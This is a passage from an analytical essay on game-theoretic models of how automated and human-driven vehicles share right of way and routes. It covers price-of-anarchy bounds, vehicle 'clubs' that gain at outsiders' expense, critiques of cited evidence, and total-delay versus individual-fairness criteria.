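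This is compatible with Khakpour and colleagues' finding that a model of selfish drivers fit best, because they tested only two values of social value orientation. Every driver had an orientation of zero degrees in the equilibrium version and 45 degrees in the joint version. Real drivers may differ from one another, and many may lie between these values. An intermediate weight, estimated separately for each driver, might have predicted the Washington recordings better than either version, but the study didn't include one.

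The estimated weight on the other driver's payoff may partly reflect how much time a driver has to spare, so better predictions would not prove that drivers care about each other.

### Telling the classes apart

The crossing game shows which encounters would distinguish the classes of model. Suppose A has legal priority, and B loses 4 seconds by waiting if it has no reason to hurry, or the equivalent of 20 seconds if its passenger is late.

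| How the vehicles decide | B is not in a hurry | B has a late passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Each minimizes its own loss and follows the priority rule | A goes first | A goes first |
| They minimize their total loss | Either order | B goes first |
| They can make a binding agreement with payment | A goes first | B goes first and pays A |

When B is not in a hurry, all three rows allow A to go first, so seeing A do so is no evidence for any of them. The rows differ clearly only when B has a late passenger, which a camera above the road can't show. If B goes first, a researcher who doesn't know about the passenger might mistake B for an aggressive driver. Even a researcher who did know couldn't tell from the video whether A yielded out of consideration or because B had paid.

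Recordings are just as limited as evidence of whether drivers have complete or incomplete information. The solver in Khakpour and colleagues' equilibrium version uses every driver's costs to compute the plans. They did not compare this version with one in which drivers are uncertain about each other, so its success doesn't show that real drivers know each other's aims. A simulator experiment could test this by telling some participants that the other driver is late and leaving the rest to guess.

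Recordings can still help a planner choose how to predict people. So far, they support treating drivers as mostly self-interested, responsive to each other and prone to mistakes. They do not test coalitions with enforceable payments, because the recorded drivers had no way to make such agreements. The joint version's lower accuracy is therefore a reason not to expect human drivers to choose what is best for everyone combined, but it is not evidence against coalitions between connected automated vehicles.

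## Who gains and who loses when vehicles compete or form groups?

Drivers who mostly pursue their own interests can still keep the total time lost to a minimum. In the crossing game, self-interest can lead one vehicle to yield to the other, which gives the lowest possible total loss of 4 seconds. In other situations, self-interest wastes time. Agreements between vehicles can also waste time, because a group may gain at the expense of everyone outside it.

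### The price of anarchy

The social cost of an outcome is the sum of all players' costs. The price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium.

| Equilibrium of the crossing game | Total loss | Ratio to the best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No one in a hurry: one goes, one yields | 4 s | 1 |
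| No one in a hurry: both randomize | 11.8 s | 2.9 |
| B has a late passenger: A yields | 4 s | 1 |
| B has a late passenger: B yields | 20 s | 5 |
| B has a late passenger: both randomize | 33.2 s | 8.3 |

The price of stability is 1 with or without the late passenger, so vehicles acting in their own interest can still reach the best outcome. They may also settle on a worse equilibrium, so the price of anarchy is 2.9 without the late passenger and 8.3 with the late passenger. In studies that leave out random strategies, these last two values would be 1 and 5.

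These ratios depend on what the costs include. If they also include 20 seconds per vehicle for driving through the area without delay, the totals for the first two rows become 44 and 51.8 seconds. The price of anarchy then falls from 2.9 to 1.2, although the delays are the same.

### Limits on the loss

With many vehicles, no one can list every equilibrium, so researchers prove upper limits instead. Hu and colleagues prove an upper limit for the equilibrium that minimizes their potential function.

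The waste comes from vehicles passing close to each other. Suppose A can leave B more room by slowing down, but would lose 3.5 seconds. If A keeps its speed, the close pass is as bad for each vehicle as losing 3 seconds. A therefore keeps its speed, since its own loss is 3 seconds instead of 3.5, but the total loss is 6 seconds instead of 3.5, a ratio of 1.7. If A lost only slightly more than 3 seconds by slowing down, the ratio would be almost 2.

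It cannot exceed 2 if the two vehicles in every pair mind closeness equally and no cost is negative. Because the potential Φ counts closeness once per pair and the social cost C counts it twice, C lies between Φ and 2Φ. Let s be the equilibrium that minimizes Φ and o the outcome with the lowest social cost. Then

C(s) ≤ 2Φ(s) ≤ 2Φ(o) ≤ 2C(o).

The guarantee does not cover other equilibria, which may be worse. It also weakens when vehicles give different weights to being close to each other. If rescaling the vehicles' costs by factors pᵢ gives an exact potential, the limit becomes twice the ratio of the largest factor to the smallest. For the nine vehicles of different sizes that Hu and colleagues simulated, before they added noise to the weights, this limit is almost 1,000. That is too high to be of much use, though the actual loss may be far smaller.

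In the noisy version of that simulation, the three small vehicles had 62% of the total cost after rescaling, and the three large ones had 9%. The small vehicles are most sensitive to closeness, so they move out of the way. Rescaling lowered the total cost from 63.3 to 57.2, but the medium vehicles' cost rose by a quarter while the large vehicles' cost halved.

In *How Bad is Selfish Driving?*, Zanardi, Sessa and colleagues (2022) derived a limit that holds even for the worst equilibrium, provided no vehicle randomizes. They treat driving as a congestion game, in which players compete for resources that become more costly as more players use them. The resources are small cells of road at particular moments. Each vehicle occupies the cells under it and, at further levels of the model, the cells around it, so two vehicles can raise each other's costs without touching.

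If the cost of a cell rises in proportion to the number of vehicles using it, the worst equilibrium costs at most 2.5 times the optimum. If the cost rises with the square of that number, the limit is 9.6. Costs that concern only one vehicle, such as travel time and comfort, bring the limit down. Suppose every vehicle's personal costs are at least r times its congestion costs, both in equilibrium and at the optimum. In the proportional case, the limit of Zanardi and colleagues then simplifies to

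(5 + 3r)/(2 + 3r),

which is 1.6 for r = 1 and 1.2 for r = 4. The proof assumes that each vehicle picks a whole trajectory from a finite list at the start and keeps to it, and that vehicles affect each other only through distance.

To measure the loss when vehicles can react, Zanardi and colleagues trained simulated drivers by trial and error. Drivers that each learned for themselves represented equilibria, and a single program that controlled all the vehicles represented the optimum. The table gives the cost of the worst equilibrium they found divided by the lowest cost they found.

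| Vehicles | Intersection | Merge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.28 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1.18 | 1.27 |

Zanardi and colleagues conclude that selfish driving is quite efficient and that central control brings only marginal improvements. However, a difference of up to 41% is more than marginal, and they acknowledge that the true ratios are higher, since only five to ten training runs per case produced stable policies. The percentages do not measure extra delay, because the costs combine time, comfort and closeness with a bonus for arriving.

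Different training runs produced different "driving cultures", in which the vehicles crossed in different orders. A vehicle that had to wait in one culture could go early in another, only because the training had gone differently.

### Exclusive clubs

A strong equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which no group of players can all gain by changing their choices together. Both pure equilibria of the crossing game are strong because the vehicle that goes first already loses nothing.

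*Equilibria in Routing Games With Connected Autonomous Vehicles May Not Be Strong* (Psarou, Descormier and Kucharski, 2025) describes a traffic network where such a group can form. The paper is about route choice, not right of way. Ten connected cars and five human-driven ones travel between the same two points and can take a short or a long route. At first they all take the short one. No car would gain by switching alone, and total travel time is as low as it can be.

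The two routes meet at a signal with a 50-second cycle. The long route gets 19 seconds of green and the short one 21. If at least two cars take the long route, the signal adapts overnight to give that route 31 seconds and the short one 9. Cars 1, 5 and 6 can trigger this change by switching together, and Psarou and colleagues call such a group a club.

| Travel time in seconds | All on the short route | Cars 1, 5 and 6 switch | After others react |
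|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 58 | 52 | 57 |
| Car 5 | 59 | 52 | 52 |
| Car 6 | 59 | 57 | 56 |
| Car 0 | 27 | 77 | 54 |
| Car 7 | 51 | 59 | 60 |
| Average of the ten connected cars | 48.3 | 56.6 | 59.9 |

The three members save 15 seconds in total, while the other seven connected cars lose 98. Car 0 loses the most time and does better by switching too, after which one human driver also switches. The club's members are still slightly better off than at the start, but the average for the connected cars is now 24% higher.

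Human drivers also lose, though it is unclear how much. The paper reports that travel times rose by about 30% for all vehicles when the club first formed, and that human drivers fared only slightly worse than connected cars. But connected cars' travel times rose by 17%, which is inconsistent with those two statements taken together.

Clubs cannot form in this network if the signal is fixed. The long route is empty before the club switches, so the last member to drive through would be at least as fast there alone as behind the other members. If it gained by switching with them, it would also gain by switching alone, and the starting point would not have been an equilibrium. The members gain only because their number changes the signal, which takes green time from everyone else.

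The model does not include payments. If it did, the outsiders could pay the three cars up to the value of 98 seconds to stay on the short route, and the three cars would accept anything above the value of 15 seconds. This would restore the best outcome, but it would also reward the three cars for threatening to make others late.

Psarou and colleagues found 244 combinations of signal timings and traffic levels that allow clubs, all in a small network designed for the purpose. They leave open how often clubs would arise on real roads. To organize a club, the leader needs the travel times for all 1,024 combinations of the ten cars' choices. The researchers suggest that a fleet operator could get these from overnight simulations.

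### When a fleet's cars wave each other through

A similar problem can arise with right of way. Suppose a fleet car on a main road slows to let another car from the same fleet enter from a side road. The entering car avoids a 10-second wait. The car that slows loses 2 seconds, and so does each car close behind it.

| Other owners' cars close behind | Fleet's gain | Others' loss | Change in total delay |
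|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 s | 0 s | 8 s less |
| 2 | 8 s | 4 s | 4 s less |
| 4 | 8 s | 8 s | None |
| 8 | 8 s | 16 s | 8 s more |

The fleet gains 8 seconds however many cars are behind, so it has no reason to stop at four. Courteous human drivers impose the same delay, but they usually let in whoever is waiting, so a driver who loses 2 seconds today may be let in tomorrow. If the fleet lets in only its own cars, other drivers share the delay and never get the benefit.

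Unlike a member of the routing club, the car that slows down gains nothing, so the manoeuvre requires a common owner, a payment or an expectation that the favour will be returned. The manoeuvre does not need an adaptive signal, as the club does. The proof that fixed signals prevent clubs relies on a car being no slower when it switches routes alone. That condition fails here, because the car on the side road can enter only if the other car makes room.

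Some exchanges within a fleet harm no one. If the first and third cars in a queue belong to the same fleet and trade places, the outsider between them still goes second. A fair rule could let vehicles give away their own turn but not delay anyone in between. Under this rule, the fleet car on the main road could make room only if no one is close behind it.

Adaptive signals would let a fleet copy the routing club more directly. If a signal gives a side road more green time when several cars arrive together, the fleet can group its cars to trigger the longer green. It can't do this at a four-way stop, because each car takes one turn.

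A driver outside a fleet who has to wait cannot tell whether one fleet car deliberately made room for another or the gap was an ordinary one in traffic. Psarou and colleagues propose monitoring collective routing patterns in ways that protect privacy. For right of way, a regulator could compare how often a fleet's cars make room for each other with how often they make room for other vehicles in similar situations.

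### Cooperative control among human drivers

Cooperation can also fail because some of the vehicles it relies on do not take part. Fang and colleagues cite two figures from earlier work to support this, but neither is good evidence. They report that field experiments found efficiency losses of up to 14% in mixed traffic, and that control which ignores individual needs can increase accidents by 5%.

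The source cited for the 14% figure is a 2023 journal article by Mohit Garg and Mélanie Bouroche. Garg's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Exploiting Connected Autonomous Vehicles to Improve Mixed Traffic Safety and Efficiency*, lists the article among its publications and reports computer simulations of a motorway, not field experiments. In the simulations, the cars follow each other and change lanes, but they do not negotiate who goes first.

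The closest match to the 14% is a test of longer following distances. Garg increased the time gap from 0.6 to 1 second for connected cars and from 1.5 to 2 seconds for human drivers. With no lost messages, travel time rose by 14% when connected cars made up 40% or 70% of traffic, while near-collisions fell by 61% and 75% respectively. The match is imperfect because travel time rose by 19% when connected cars made up 20% of traffic. If this is the source, the 14% is the added travel time from keeping a safer distance, rather than a reduction in the benefits of cooperation when human drivers are present.

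Judging by its title, the source cited for the 5% is about storing data close to connected vehicles, so it is unlikely to contain accident figures. Without a better source, the number should not count as evidence.

An earlier study from the same group, *Can Connected Autonomous Vehicles really improve mixed traffic efficiency in realistic scenarios?* (Garg, Johnston and Bouroche, 2021), addresses the question more directly. It simulated half an hour of the morning rush on a 7 km stretch of Ireland's M50 motorway. A connected car follows another connected car closely because it receives that car's speed and acceleration by radio. Behind a human driver, or when messages fail to arrive, it relies on its own sensors and leaves a longer gap.

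| Share of connected cars | Minutes per km, no messages lost | Minutes per km, 70% of messages lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.521 | – |
| 20% | 1.542 | 1.545 |
| 40% | 1.400 | 1.464 |
| 70% | 1.360 | 1.503 |

When 20% of cars were connected, traffic was about 1% slower than when none were. This difference is small enough to be chance, because the study ran each case only once, but Garg and colleagues cite other simulations in which low shares also made traffic worse. Larger shares shortened travel times, but at 70%, lost messages removed most of that benefit. Lost messages raised a congestion index by 29% at that share and by 12% at 40%. The study's abstract swaps these two figures.

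The best evidence about junctions comes from Fang and colleagues' own simulations. Other methods besides the coalitional game also became dangerous among human drivers. When connected cars made up 37.5% of traffic, a method that plans paths for all vehicles together had collisions in 23% of runs, and another rival had them in 21%. Yet when the share of connected cars was low, these two methods had slightly shorter delays than the Tongji method, so comparing delays alone would have favoured the most dangerous controllers.

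Cooperative control can thus impose a risk on people who have no part in the cooperation.

### Total delay or individual treatment

The routing club increases total delay and harms outsiders, so people who judge traffic by total delay and people who judge it by how each road user is treated would both reject it. They disagree about arrangements that reduce total delay by making particular people wait.

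The best argument for judging rules by total delay is that a person who waits on one trip may go first on another. Suppose everyone is late on one trip in ten, and waiting then counts as losing 20 seconds instead of 4. If a coin toss decides who yields, each person loses an average of 2.8 seconds per encounter. If the vehicle with less to lose yields, with a coin toss for ties, the average falls to about 2.1. Everyone would choose the second rule in advance, although it sometimes makes them wait. Harsanyi defended adding up people's welfare on similar grounds, arguing that an impartial person would choose as if equally likely to end up in anyone's position.

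But people do not always change places. Someone who is never late loses 2 seconds on average under the coin toss and 2.2 under the other rule. For some road users the difference is much larger. Suppose a resident has to cross a main road every morning as a line of 20 cars approaches. Letting the resident cross first would delay each car by 2 seconds, or 40 seconds in total, while waiting for the line to pass takes the resident 30 seconds. A controller that minimizes total delay makes the resident wait every day and get nothing in return, even though the drivers would hardly notice a 2-second delay.

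The best argument for looking at how each person is treated is that a sum of gains and losses allows many trivial gains to outweigh one person's substantial loss, and that person may have had legal priority and never agreed to give it up. Fang and colleagues also argue that human drivers resist giving up their own preferences for the group, so a plan that treats them badly may not achieve the predicted total.

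Those who favor minimizing total delay can respond by giving long waits more weight. If the controller minimizes the sum of squared delays, the resident's wait counts as 900 and the drivers' delays as 80, so the resident goes first. This answers much of the objection, but choosing how much extra weight to give a long wait is already a judgment about how to treat individuals.

Judging by individual treatment also has a weakness, because it needs a baseline for measuring harm. If no one may be worse off than today, a city could not add a pedestrian crossing that delays drivers by a few seconds. The rule would also protect car 0's 27-second trip as firmly as the resident's right to cross the road, even if that trip time is only a lucky result of existing signal timings.

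Compensation, in money or karma credits, can satisfy both sides. But pedestrians and drivers of older cars have no radio to receive it, so a limit on how long anyone has to wait is a more practical way to protect them.
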